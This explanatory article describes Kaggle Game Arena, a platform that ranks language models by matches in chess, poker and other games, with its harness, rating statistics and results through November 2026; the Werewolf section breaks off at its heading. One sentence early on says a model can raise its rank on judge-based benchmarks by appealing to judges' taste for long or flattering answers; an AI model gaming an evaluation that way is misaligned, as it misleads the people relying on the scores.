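# Kaggle Game Arena: ranking language models by having them play games

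## Why the platform was built and how a match is run

Kaggle Game Arena is a public benchmarking platform that ranks language models by their results in games against each other. A language model is an AI system that is trained on large amounts of text and answers in text. The models on the platform are general-purpose systems such as GPT, Claude and Gemini, rather than programs built for one game. Google announced the platform on August 4, 2025, with chess as the first game. By November 2026, its combined ranking covered 39 models and ten games.

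Kaggle is a website for data-science competitions, founded in 2010, which Google bought in 2017 (Virtualization Review, *Google's Kaggle Game Arena AI Models Hold Chess Tourney to Evaluate Performance*, 2025). Its staff built Game Arena, which launched in 2025, with the research laboratory Google DeepMind and the Office of the CTO at Google Cloud. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026), the platform's technical report, traces the idea to a discussion between the DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis, Minmin Chen, Ya Xu, Kate Olszewska and Nate Keating.

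The Google post *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (Kelly, 2026) exaggerates when it calls the platform "independent." Google owns Kaggle, people at Google chose the games and the prompts, and Google's Gemini models compete in the ranking. This conflict of interest hardly affects the individual results, because a checkmate counts the same whoever hosts the match. It could affect the choice of games, prompts and rules, and the main protection there is that the code is public.

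### The case for games

Most tests of language models are static benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. Two well-known examples are MMLU, which tests knowledge, and GSM8K, which consists of math word problems. Once the best models answer nearly every question correctly, the scores no longer tell them apart, which researchers call saturation. Another problem is contamination, where the questions or their answers end up in the text used to train later models, so a high score may reflect memory. Google's launch post, *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence*, gives both problems as reasons for trying something else.

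Chatbot Arena and MT-bench already offered an alternative. Chatbot Arena asks the public to vote on which of two models gave the better answer, and MT-bench uses a strong language model as the judge. New questions keep arriving, so saturation and memorized answers are not much of a threat. But Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues object that both human and machine judges apply inconsistent standards and tend to favor long or flattering answers. A model can therefore raise its ranking by appealing to the judge's preferences.

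A game needs no judge, because its rules determine who won. It also gets harder as the field improves, because the opponents get better. AI researchers have used games this way for decades, from Deep Blue in chess to AlphaGo in Go and Libratus in poker, but those were specialized systems. Google acknowledges in the launch post that the chess program Stockfish would beat every leading language model "without a doubt." The platform uses chess to measure systems that nobody designed to play it, rather than to produce strong chess.

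The argument is stronger against subjective judging than against contamination. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues write that the complexity of games rules out rote memorization. Yet they also suspect that memorized openings help explain why the weaker models make few illegal moves early in a chess game, and they added a second version of the benchmark with varied openings. The internet is full of chess games and advice, but the test is protected because a game soon reaches positions no one has written about, where memory of particular games is of little use. Google also claims in the launch post that planning and adapting in a game resemble the thinking needed in science and business, but that claim needs separate evidence.

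Researchers were already testing language models on games by 2025. GTBench covered ten strategic tasks, and PokerBench compiled 11,000 poker situations with recommended plays. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues complain that most such benchmarks are one-off releases and that many rest on too few games. Because luck outweighs skill over short stretches of poker, they had each model play about 180,000 hands, compared with roughly 3,800 in PokerBattle, an earlier online experiment. Game Arena mostly adds scale and a promise to keep running.

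### One turn of a game

The harness is the software that connects a model to a game. It describes the game to the model in text, reads the model's reply and enforces the rules.

The harness first sends the model a short message with the current position in Forsyth-Edwards Notation (a one-line code for where every piece stands), the full list of moves played so far, and the color the model is playing. The message ends with instructions to play the strongest move, make sure it is legal, reason step by step, and finish with a line that gives the move in standard chess notation. It includes both the position and the move list because some early models misread the one-line code but could follow the moves. The instructions specify the strongest move because a model could otherwise sensibly take the task to be a friendly or entertaining game.

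The model then replies with its reasoning and a single move. If the move is legal, the harness updates the board and the opponent moves next. If the move is illegal or unreadable, the model gets a retry, called a "rethink." The harness adds one line stating that the move was not legal and asking for another. The line does not include the reason, such as a pinned piece. In chess, the model gets three retries per turn and loses the game if all of them fail.

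The same kind of error that loses a whole game in chess loses at most one hand in poker and one action in Werewolf, a party game of hidden roles that the models play in conversation. In poker, a second illegal action in a row becomes a check, or a fold if there is a bet to answer. In Werewolf, a model that runs out of retries forfeits the turn.

In chess and poker, the harness doesn't list the legal moves, so the model has to work them out from the text. A chess rating therefore reflects both how well a model keeps track of the board and how well it chooses among the available moves. Listing the legal moves would isolate the second ability more cleanly. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues kept the two together, but they count retries separately, so readers can at least see which models struggle with the rules.

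The models also have no tools. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues access them through their makers' commercial APIs at default settings, without extra training for the games or any way to look things up. A model that could run code might write a search program or download Stockfish, and the match would then measure how well it did that. Under the platform's rules, the model must do all its calculation in its own text.

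A rating therefore applies to a model in a particular harness, and the harness can noticeably affect it. In *Schedule, Rank, Profile*, the platform's paper on continuous ranking, Plomecka, Yan and colleagues (2026) re-ran eight models under an updated harness between two editions of the ten-game ranking. All eight models' ratings rose, by 21 to 101 points. The ratings of fifteen models whose entries stayed the same moved by at most 27 points in either direction. The field of opponents also changed, but it changed for both groups, so most of the difference between them probably comes from the harness.

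After every turn the platform stores the complete game state, the model's action and any explanation it gave, so anyone can replay a match move by move with the explanations alongside. Google DeepMind and Kaggle have published the game environments, harnesses, prompt templates and evaluation scripts, together with the full record of the games behind the technical report. Outsiders can use these to recompute the ratings or look for mistakes. Rerunning the matches is harder because it costs money and companies withdraw old models. The explanation a model produces on the way to a move is useful evidence about how it plays, but may not show what determined the choice.

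### From results to ratings

The platform launched with a knockout chess tournament among eight models, which Google openly presented as a show. The Decoder's *Eight frontier AI models battle in chess for Game Arena's first tournament* reported on the day that the real ranking would come from matches played in the background. A knockout ranks players below first place poorly, because one bad match eliminates a player and much depends on who meets whom.

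The background matches form a round-robin, in which every model plays every other model many times. In the technical report, each pair plays 40 games of chess, 20 with each color, so that the advantage of moving first cancels out. In the launch post, the figure was more than a hundred per pair. The drawback of a round-robin is that the number of games grows quickly as models are added. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs for n models, so ten models form 45 pairs and 39 models form 741. For the ten-game ranking, the platform therefore stopped giving every pair the same number of games and now assigns fewer to pairs whose order is already clear.

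To turn the results into a ranking, the platform uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method from 1952. It assigns each player i a single positive number, the strength γᵢ, and supposes that

P(i beats j) = γᵢ / (γᵢ + γⱼ).

A computer then searches for the strengths under which the recorded results are most probable, counting a draw as half a win and half a loss. Since strengths of this kind are awkward to read, the platform converts them to the Elo scale familiar from chess, with R = 400 · log₁₀ γ. Putting this into the first formula gives the expected score of a player whose rating is d points above the opponent's:

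expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

A player rated 100 points above its opponent should collect about 64 percent of the game points, or between 25 and 26 points over 40 games. This is because 10^(−0.25) is about 0.56, and 1/1.56 is 0.64. Players with equal ratings should split the points evenly.

Chess organizations and websites commonly update a player's rating as new results come in, because people improve and decline. A given version of a language model does not change, so the platform can calculate ratings from all the results at once, regardless of the order of the games.

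The method also predicts results between players who have never met. If A is rated 100 points above B, and B is rated 100 points above C, then A should score 0.76 against C. This assumes that one number is enough to describe each player's strength. If A usually beats B, B usually beats C, and C usually beats A, no set of ratings can reproduce that pattern, and the fit will rate the three close together as if they were evenly matched.

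The platform uses a bootstrap to estimate how uncertain its ratings are, given the limited number of games. It randomly resamples the recorded games, so that some appear more than once and others not at all, and recomputes the ratings. After many repetitions (500 in the ten-game ranking), it reports the range that holds the middle 95 percent of each model's ratings. In the technical report's chess ranking, 28 points separate the top two models, but each interval spans 200 points or more, so it is unclear which is better. The bootstrap also accounts only for chance in which games occurred. A misleading prompt or a badly chosen game would bias every resample in the same way without widening the interval.

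Elo ratings measure only differences. Adding 500 points to every model's rating leaves all the expected scores unchanged, so someone has to choose which rating counts as zero. In the technical report, the lowest-rated chess model is set to 0, so its interval runs from 0 to 0 even though its strength is as uncertain as any other model's. In the ten-game ranking, the lowest-rated model changes as new models are added, so Plomecka and colleagues hold fixed the average rating of the fifteen unchanged models.

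The rating scale has no top, so a better model can always be placed above the current best, whereas scores on a 100-question test stop at 100. But the ratings do not by themselves measure progress. If every model in the pool improved by the same amount, the ratings would not change. A model can even lose points without getting worse. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 fell from 311 to 284 between the 23-model and 39-model editions of the ten-game ranking, although its entry was the same and the pool had gained sixteen new models. Measuring progress requires a fixed opponent. For chess, Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues played the models against Stockfish at several strength settings, though they warn that the comparison is less reliable outside the range those settings cover.

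Like a list of questions, a game can become saturated, even though its rating scale has no maximum. Computer scientists have solved two of the ten games. In checkers, perfect play by both sides leads to a draw, and in four in a row the first player can always win. Two models that had mastered either game would split their points evenly, however much they differed in other tasks. The games were still far from that point in November 2026, when ratings in each one spanned roughly 1,000 points or more.

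### From one game to ten

Chess was the platform's only game for its first half year. On February 2, 2026, Google added poker and Werewolf. Kelly's reason was that chess players see the whole board, while people outside games mostly make decisions without knowing everything. Poker adds hidden cards and luck, and Werewolf adds conversation and lying. Both games also have their own measures of success, since chips won and team victories do not fit a simple table of wins between two players.

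In June 2026 Kaggle introduced Dark Hex, a board game in which an opponent's piece stays hidden until a player tries to play on the cell it occupies. By the autumn the combined ranking covered ten games. Five are board games with nothing hidden: chess, checkers, four in a row, dots and boxes, and Lines of Action. Poker, Dark Hex and a bargaining game are two-player games with incomplete information. The last two, a word-association game modeled on Codenames and a coin-collecting game, are played between teams, each made up of two copies of one model.

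Google's launch post named Go and poker as the next games, with video games to follow. Poker was added, but the ten games on the list do not include Go or any video game. Werewolf is not part of the combined ranking either.

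## Chess: the exhibition, the full tournament and the engine analysis

### The exhibition of August 2025

OpenAI's o3 won the knockout tournament that opened the platform from August 5 to 7, 2025. The other seven entrants were OpenAI's o4-mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus, xAI's Grok 4, DeepSeek R1 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2. The organizers used preliminary test matches to seed the models, according to the Chess.com article *Which AI Model Is The Best At Chess?* (2025). A match had up to four games, and Take Take Take's *Kaggle Game Arena AI Exhibition Tournament* gives 2.5 points as the score needed to advance. But the models kept playing after a match was decided, which is why so many scores are 4–0.

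All four quarterfinals ended that way. o3 beat Kimi K2, o4-mini beat DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro beat Claude 4 Opus, and Grok 4 beat Gemini 2.5 Flash. In the semifinals, o3 beat o4-mini 4–0 and Grok 4 beat Gemini 2.5 Pro 3–2, according to Chessdom's *Grok vs o3 Open AI is the final of Kaggle Arena*. An Armageddon game, a single tiebreak in which a draw counts as a win for Black, decided the second match. o3 won the final 4–0 against Grok 4. Gemini 2.5 Pro took third place by beating o4-mini 3.5–0.5, according to *OpenAI's o3 Crushes Grok 4 In Final*.

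Kimi K2 lost all four of its games through illegal moves, and no game lasted more than eight moves. Pinhata (2025), in *Grok 4 Dominates AI Chess Tournament Day 1*, looked at the comments the model wrote alongside its moves and found two kinds of failure. At times it tracked the position of every piece correctly but got the rules for how pieces move wrong. In other games it was wrong about which squares the pieces were on. It played good moves while it could follow a known opening, but its play got much worse soon after it left the opening.

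Illegal moves decided many of the other games too. The match between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Opus was the only quarterfinal in which more games ended in checkmate than in forfeit. Even there, the winner played loosely. In the fourth game Gemini was 32 points of material ahead (a pawn counts as one point and a queen as nine) but still left pieces where Claude could take them. Google's Demis Hassabis had predicted weak play when he announced the event as a test of how well language models play games, adding "spoiler: not very well atm!"

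The expert commentary shows how easily a few games can mislead. After the first day, when Grok 4's opponent gave away several pieces, Pinhata judged that Grok had played the best chess of the field and seemed free of the other models' weaknesses. Two days later, in the final, Grok faced o3, which didn't give pieces away. The former world champion Magnus Carlsen, commenting on the match, compared Grok to a club player who "has learnt theory and literally knows nothing else." He put Grok's rating at around 800, slightly above a beginner, and o3's at around 1200, a typical hobby player, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI o3 checkmates Grok in a chess showdown*.

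A short calculation makes the same point. Suppose one model is 100 rating points stronger than another, so that it wins each game with probability p = 0.64, and suppose there are no draws. Over four games its chances are:

- winning the match outright: p⁴ + 4p³(1 − p) ≈ 0.545
- a 2–2 tie: 6p²(1 − p)² ≈ 0.32
- losing the match: about 0.14

If tiebreaks are coin flips, a model 100 points better than every opponent it meets wins each match about 70 percent of the time and three matches in a row about 35 percent of the time. So it would fail to win the bracket in roughly two tournaments out of three.

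o3's own record is better evidence than this suggests. With a lead of only 100 points, a model would win twelve games out of twelve about once in 200 attempts, so o3 was probably further ahead of its three opponents than that. But four of the twelve wins came from Kimi K2's illegal moves, and o3 never met Gemini 2.5 Pro.

### The round-robins

Chessdom's *AI models chess rating list published* (2025) quotes the organizers as reporting "40+ matches per pairing" in the round-robin behind the platform's first real ranking, well short of the hundred-plus in Google's launch post. If two models are equally strong and never draw, chance alone can move the score of a 40-game match by about 15 percentage points either way, or roughly 110 rating points. With 100 games, this falls to about 70 rating points. The final ratings are steadier than the result for any single pair because each is based on games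 against all seven opponents.

The published list also gave the models estimated ratings on a human scale, including 1686 for o3 and 1395 for Grok 4. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues describe how the platform estimates such ratings from the models' games against Stockfish. Each of Stockfish's reduced skill settings has an approximate rating on the scale of CCRL, a group that rates chess programs by having them play each other. If a model scores more than half the points against a setting rated 1500, for example, and less than half against one rated 1800, its rating lies between the two, and its scores determine where.

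This method has two weaknesses besides being unreliable outside the calibrated range. CCRL ratings come from programs playing other programs, so they don't translate directly into human ratings. A chess engine running at reduced strength also makes different mistakes from a person, or from a language model that has lost track of the board. Carlsen's guesses were lower than this method's estimates by about 500 points for o3 and 600 for Grok. Both sets of estimates put the two models in the same order, with roughly the same gap between them. But neither set comes from games against rated people, and the models' level in human terms is uncertain by several hundred points.

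The rating gap fits the result of the final. A 291-point lead gives an expected score of 84 percent per game, so a player with that lead would sweep a four-game match about half the time if there were no draws.

The technical report contains a newer and better documented round-robin. It covers eleven models available in February 2026. Each of the 55 pairs played 40 games, so each model played 400. The table gives the ratings with their 95 percent intervals. The last column comes from a second tournament with set openings, discussed below.

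| Model | Standard start | Set openings |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 1325 (1217–1428) | 1253 (1165–1371) |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 1297 (1205–1405) | 1263 (1157–1381) |
| o3 | 1009 (928–1107) | 934 (839–1032) |
| GPT-5.2 | 933 (849–1018) | 889 (779–985) |
| Grok 4 | 773 (701–868) | 739 (643–821) |
| Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning | 632 (556–725) | 635 (565–726) |
| GPT-5 mini | 525 (425–603) | 484 (415–578) |
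| Claude Opus 4.5 | 236 (163–323) | 252 (185–322) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 189 (124–277) | 228 (146–312) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 122 (50–211) | 102 (22–185) |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0 | 0 |

The differences between groups of models are very large. Gemini 3 Pro Preview should score about 86 percent against o3, while Claude Opus 4.5 should score only about half a point against o3 in a 40-game match. o3 again leads Grok 4, by 236 rating points. This only roughly matches the August gap, but it comes from a separate set of games and a different field.

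Within a group, the order is much less certain. The intervals look surprisingly wide for 400 games per model, partly because every rating in the table is measured relative to DeepSeek V3.2. Uncertainty about DeepSeek's strength therefore widens all the other intervals. Playing more games narrows the intervals only slowly. Plomecka and colleagues describe a larger chess round-robin, played between December 2025 and May 2026, in which 18 models played 680 games each. The top two finished 6.7 points apart, and the interval for that difference ran from 62 points in one direction to 67 in the other.

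The largest rating gaps are also less precise than they look. A model rated 700 points above its opponent wins all 40 games of a match about half the time, again ignoring draws, so a 40–0 result fits a true gap of either 700 or 1,300 points. The estimated gap between the top and bottom of the table therefore depends mostly on results involving the models in between.

### Where the games are decided

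To see how each model wins or loses, which a rating doesn't show, Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues ran every position through Stockfish, which evaluates positions in centipawns (hundredths of a pawn). They converted these evaluations into estimated winning chances, scaled each game to a common length, and averaged the curves for each model.

The models are about level in the opening and separate in the middlegame. The two Gemini models gradually gain an advantage, while DeepSeek V3.2 and the Claude models steadily lose ground. Gemini 3 Pro Preview's curve rises against almost every opponent and ends close to certain victory. The exception is Gemini 3 Flash Preview, against which it stays near even, as their ratings would suggest.

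Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues conclude that the important differences lie in middlegame and endgame decisions rather than in opening moves. This is probably right, but the curves alone are weaker support than they seem. Because every game starts from an equal position, two models' curves would also begin together and then spread apart if one model's moves were slightly worse by a constant amount throughout the game.

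The retries add a second kind of evidence. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues counted how often the harness had to ask for another move:

| Models | Retries per game |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | fewer than 0.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | usually well below 1 |
| o3, Grok 4, Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning | about 0.5 to 1.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek V3.2 | more than 5, often more than 10 |

Models that need fewer retries are usually stronger, but o3 needed more than GPT-5.2 and still has the higher rating. In games with many retries, only about 10 to 20 percent of the retries came in the first half. The weak models of early 2026 could thus handle the board until much later in a game than Kimi K2 could in August 2025.

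A common mistake was to ignore a check by proposing a move that left the king under attack. This suggests that illegal moves are partly a result of playing badly, as well as a cause of losing. A side in a worse position is in check more often, and a player in check may have only two or three legal moves instead of the usual dozens. The same model also needed more retries against stronger opponents, which fits this explanation. A high retry count therefore isn't a pure measure of whether a model knows the rules.

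### The memorized-openings objection

The openings may have been level because the models had memorized them. Chess literature covers the first moves of the game thoroughly, and a model could recite them without understanding the position. Carlsen's remark about Grok and Pinhata's account of Kimi K2 both amount to this objection. It became a practical concern with the 2026 models, which all favored the Sicilian Defense, in which Black answers the advance of White's king's pawn by moving the c-pawn two squares. A ranking built on one opening might largely reflect which model had memorized that opening best.

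Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues therefore ran the tournament again with set openings. Each game began with one move already made by each side, in one of the 20 most popular such positions on the chess site Lichess. Everything else stayed the same.

The order barely changed, as the last column of the ratings table shows. The two Gemini models swapped places, with ten points between them, and the other nine models kept theirs. The largest rating change was o3's loss of 75 points, which is well within the uncertainty. The Stockfish curves and the pattern of retries also looked similar to before.

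That is good evidence that the ranking doesn't depend on the models' favorite opening, but much weaker evidence about memorization in general. The 20 most popular openings are also the ones people have written about most, and after one move by each side, a model that has memorized opening theory can keep following it for another ten or fifteen moves. A harder test would start from positions people rarely play, such as those in Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces on the back row.

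The set openings also can't show whether a model plays well because it reasons well in general or because it had a lot of chess practice. If a company trained its model on millions of games, or rewarded it for winning them, the model would have chess knowledge that isn't tied to an opening and would do well from any of the 20 positions. That would be real chess skill, but weaker evidence of general reasoning.

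### The November 2026 ratings

By November 2026 the chess ranking had grown to 39 models. Plomecka and colleagues computed it from 8,838 games, or about 12 for each pair that met. Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 1648 (interval 1608–1687), ahead of Gemini 3.8 Flash with 1459 (1422–1496) and GPT-6 Astra with 1437 (1400–1467). The scores for second and third place are too close to determine their order, but Gemini 4 Carbon is clearly first and should score about 75 percent against Gemini 3.8 Flash.

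Google's models hold six of the top seven places. This most likely reflects real strength at chess, but the ratings don't show whether it comes from general ability or from training on the game.

Writing more before each move doesn't reliably produce better chess. Grok 4.7 used about 30,000 tokens per turn (a token is a word or a piece of one) and scored 844, while Claude Fable 5.2 used about 2,200 and scored 1315. Spending more money doesn't reliably help either. GPT-6 Astra cost about 31 cents per turn and Gemini 3.7 Flash 1.2 cents, but their scores are only 38 points apart and their intervals overlap.

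The intervals are also much narrower than in the technical report, around 80 points wide for the leading models instead of 200. This is partly because Plomecka and colleagues don't reset the lowest model to zero in every resample, so the uncertainty about that model no longer spreads to all the others. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is last at 0, has its own interval, from −111 to 78.

It is tempting to set Gemini 4 Carbon's 1648 beside the 1325 of Gemini 3 Pro Preview and conclude that the best model improved by 323 points. The two numbers can't be compared in this way. In the earlier ranking zero means DeepSeek V3.2, which isn't in the later one, and in the later ranking zero means Claude Sonnet 4.5. Nor can one fix the problem by adding a constant. If only the zero point had moved, every model in both rankings would have shifted by the same amount, and the five shared models did nothing of the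 kind:

| Model | Technical report | November 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 1297 | 1215 | −82 |
| o3 | 1009 | 931 | −78 |
| GPT-5.2 | 933 | 831 | −102 |
| GPT-5 mini | 525 | 542 | +17 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 189 | 0 | −189 |

Chance accounts for some of the scatter. The models also faced a different set of opponents, and the platform had re-run Claude Sonnet 4.5 under the updated harness. The human-scale estimates from August 2025 use a third rating scale, so o3 has had chess ratings of 1686, 1009 and 931 without any evidence that it got worse.

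Comparing old and new models within a single ranking is the safer way to measure progress. Gemini 3 Flash Preview shared the top of the technical report's table, but in November it was 433 points behind the leader, Gemini 4 Carbon, and should score about three points in a 40-game match against it. o3, which won the 2025 exhibition, was 17th of the 39 models and 717 points behind Gemini 4 Carbon, so it should score less than one point in 40 games. o3 and Gemini 4 Carbon never played each other, because the platform stopped scheduling o3 in early October 2026, before Gemini 4 Carbon arrived. The prediction for that match is based entirely on the opponents they had in common and on the models that link those opponents.

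## Poker and Werewolf: hidden information, luck and deception

### How the poker benchmark works

The poker benchmark uses heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em, in which two players each hold two private cards and share up to five face-up cards dealt in stages. At each stage they can bet any amount up to all their chips, and a player wins the pot by having the better hand at the end or by betting until the other folds.

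Every hand begins with two forced bets, a small blind of 1 chip and a big blind of 2. The player who posts the small blind, called the button, acts first in the round before the shared cards appear and has the advantage of acting last in every later round. Both players start each hand with 200 chips, regardless of the previous hand's result.

Luck decides many poker hands. In one that Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues print in full, GPT-5 mini held a pair of tens against Claude Sonnet 4.5's queen and four. The tens were ahead at first, but the shared cards included a queen and a four, and GPT-5 mini lost 20 chips. To reduce the effect of luck, the platform plays every deal twice and swaps the models' seats and cards the second time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 would then get the tens, and if both models played as before, GPT-5 mini would win its 20 chips back. Some luck remains because the models may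 act differently the second time. Tournaments for poker programs commonly use this method, but Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues know of no earlier test of language models that used it.

The models play matches of 100 hands. At each decision, the harness gives a model the record of all earlier hands in the match, including both players' private cards, even when one player folded. A model can therefore look for an opponent's habits, such as folding too often, and exploit them. People at a real table learn much less, because a successful bluff normally stays hidden. Each pair of the ten models played 10,000 deals twice, for a total of 900,000 hands.

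### Winnings and playing styles

The standard measure of poker results is big blinds won per 100 hands. GPT-5.2 won 46.6 big blinds, or about 93 chips, per 100 hands and finished clearly ahead of o3. The table also shows how each model played before the shared cards appeared. The last two columns show how often a model in the big blind folded or re-raised when the button raised; the rest of the time it called.

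| Model | Big blinds per 100 hands (95% interval) | Hands played | Raises on the button | Folds to a raise | Re-raises |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | +46.6 (40 to 54) | 96% | 92% | 8% | 35% |
| o3 | +29.7 (22 to 38) | 89% | 87% | 22% | 34% |
| Grok 4 | +27.1 (15 to 39) | 92% | 95% | 13% | 57% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | +17.6 (12 to 24) | 83% | 88% | 23% | 12% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +12.8 (6 to 20) | 87% | 89% | 14% | 16% |
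| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | +5.5 (0 to 12) | 69% | 72% | 34% | 16% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | −10.1 (−18 to −2) | 79% | 79% | 24% | 29% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | −15.2 (−19 to −11) | 55% | 53% | 44% | 6% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning | −19.2 (−27 to −10) | 81% | 84% | 23% | 31% |
| GPT-5 mini | −94.9 (−103 to −87) | 90% | 98% | 21% | 18% |

GPT-5 mini would have lost less by folding every hand. A player who always folds loses half a big blind on the button and one big blind in the other seat, an average of 75 big blinds per 100 hands.

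Gemini 3 Pro Preview, which led the chess ranking at the time, folded too much. Its opponents raised on the button about 87 percent of the time, so it lost roughly 19 big blinds per 100 hands by folding to these raises, compared with about 3 for GPT-5.2. Poker-solving programs routinely play many of the hands it folded.

Playing more hands doesn't win money by itself. GPT-5.2 played about 96 percent of its hands and GPT-5 mini about 90 percent, yet they finished at opposite ends of the ranking. The two Claude models mostly called and made a profit, while Grok 4 re-raised more than half the time and made a larger profit. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues suggest that the later betting rounds may explain much of the difference. That is plausible, but their playing-style statistics cover only the first betting round.

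### Chips won and matches won

Grok 4 came third on winnings but had a winning record against only three of its nine opponents. It won 90 percent of its matches against GPT-5 mini. The winnings in the table add up to zero, and GPT-5 mini accounts for 68 percent of all net losses, so a model that took enough from it could finish high while losing slightly to most of the others. o3 won only a little more than Grok 4 in total but had a losing record only against GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2 had the highest total winnings and the best head-to-head record, winning between 57 and 76 percent of its matches against each opponent.

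GPT-5 mini won 65 percent of its matches against Gemini 3 Pro Preview despite having by far the worst chip total. A model that folds too often probably loses many matches by a little, while a reckless one loses fewer by a lot. Ranking models by chips rather than by matches won therefore penalizes recklessness more and excessive folding less.

Short events are even less reliable in poker than in chess. Kelly announced a knockout among the eight top-ranked models for February 2 to 4, 2026, with livestreamed commentary and the full ranking to be published after the final. In the round-robin, GPT-5.2 gained an average of 47 big blinds per 100-hand match, but its interval over 1,800 matches implies that single results typically varied by about 150 big blinds around that average. At that rate, it would win a match about 62 percent of the time and three in a row about 24 percent of the time. Even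 with 1,000-hand matches, its chance of winning three in a row would be only about 59 percent. The round-robin is therefore a much better guide than a knockout to which model plays best.

The same calculation shows why the platform needed so many hands. With the 3,800 hands per model of the earlier PokerBattle experiment, the uncertainty would be nearly 50 big blinds per 100 hands in either direction, as large as GPT-5.2's winning margin. Playing style also affects the uncertainty. Grok 4's interval is three times as wide as Gemini 3 Pro Preview's, although both played the same number of hands, probably because its frequent re-raising makes the pots bigger.

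### What the prompt builds in

The poker prompt contains advice on how to play, unlike the chess prompt, which contains only a request for the strongest legal move and no advice on how to find it. The platform's staff developed the poker prompt with professional players. The instructions are to maximize expected value, the average result over all the ways the cards could be dealt, by starting from game-theory-optimal play and departing from it only to exploit an opponent's habits. In a two-player game like this one, game-theory-optimal play is a strategy that no opponent can beat on average, even one who knows it in full.

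Stating the goal makes sense for the same reason as in chess. But because the strategy is also named, the ranking measures how well models carry out an approach that experts chose, and it doesn't show which models would have found a good approach on their own. Models that saw a lot of poker theory in training probably benefit most from being told the strategy.

Even with the advice, the models played differently from one another. Their re-raising rates ranged from 6 to 57 percent, which is hard to explain as small departures from one optimal strategy. Rerunning the tournament without the advice would show how much it matters.

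The prompt also requires models to justify each action with concepts such as pot odds, the cost of a call relative to the pot. Without this instruction, models in pilot tests often left out their strategic reasons, so the poker theory in their explanations is partly a product of the prompt. Total winnings don't show whether a model learned about its opponent during a match. Comparing early and late hands would be more informative, and the public records make this possible.

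### The November 2026 ranking

For the later ranking, the platform counts matches won instead of chips, so that it can rate poker with the same formula as the other games. Plomecka and colleagues rate 28 models on 29,932 matches, which comprise almost three million hands and cost about $1.04 million to run. The poker data end on October 8, so Gemini 4 Carbon, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.2 are missing. The table shows the top six, the five models that also played in the February ranking, and the bottom two.

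| Rank | Model | Rating (95% interval) | Cost per turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-6 Astra | 439 (418 to 458) | 21.7¢ |
| 2 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 417 (403 to 433) | 11.2¢ |
| 3 | GPT-5.5 | 412 (396 to 431) | 15.0¢ |
| 4 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 379 (367 to 392) | 26.2¢ |
| 5 | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 377 (362 to 391) | 1.4¢ |
| 6 | Claude Opus 5 | 375 (362 to 389) | 12.6¢ |
| 9 | GPT-5.2 | 363 (351 to 375) | 3.8¢ |
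| 13 | o3 | 333 (320 to 345) | 3.5¢ |
| 18 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 313 (301 to 326) | 8.7¢ |
| 22 | Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 297 (282 to 312) | 1.3¢ |
| 26 | GPT-5 mini | 209 (184 to 233) | 1.5¢ |
| 27 | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 187 (157 to 213) | 4.4¢ |
| 28 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0 (−76 to 66) | 3.0¢ |

GPT-6 Astra is first, but the intervals of the top three overlap. The five models from February kept their order even though the measure and most of the opponents had changed, which suggests that the ranking is fairly stable. Newer models aren't always better, since GPT-5.4 has a rating of 312, well below its predecessor GPT-5.2.

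Poker ratings are much closer together than chess ratings, partly because the matches are short, so a small gap can reflect a substantial difference in skill. GPT-6 Astra leads GPT-5.2 by 76 points and should win about 61 percent of their 100-hand matches. With the same edge per hand, it would win about 81 percent of 1,000-hand matches, and the gap would be roughly 250 points.

In a direct comparison by Plomecka and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol beat Claude Opus 5 by 118 matches to 82. The winner played less aggressively. In a sample of 20 of those matches, it bet or raised in 29 percent of its actions, compared with 50 percent for Claude Opus 5. GPT-5.6 Sol also used about twice as many reasoning tokens per turn.

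### Beliefs about hidden information

A poker ranking shows which models win, but not how accurately they estimate the opponent's cards. Joshi (2026), in *Confident at the moment of action*, measured a model's beliefs separately from its moves in a chess variant where a player wins by capturing the enemy piece that secretly holds royal status. Both players can transfer that status to another piece without telling the opponent. On every turn, the model chose a move and gave probabilities for where the opponent's royal status lay. The opponent was a fixed program, and a log recorded the true location.

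Most of the data come from one small model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. It made 62 captures after giving the captured piece at least a 50 percent chance of being the royal one, and it was right once. Three other models, one tested at two settings, were right 14 to 50 percent of the time, but each setting had only 8 to 24 such captures.

The task was so hard that no predictor Joshi tried, even one with full access to the game's internal state, reliably beat spreading the probability evenly over the opponent's pieces. The model's unjustified confidence was therefore a bigger fault than its failure to find the piece. In one game, the model put 70 percent probability on one square and 20 percent on another, captured a piece on a third square for ordinary tactical reasons, and won because that piece happened to be the royal one.

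The same problem might arise in poker, although these numbers don't apply there. Joshi points out that Game Arena scores only outcomes. A model could win at poker through sound betting habits while having a poor idea of what its opponent holds. The platform could test this by asking the model during play for probabilities about its opponent's cards and comparing them with the actual cards, which are already recorded.

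### Werewolf and its rules

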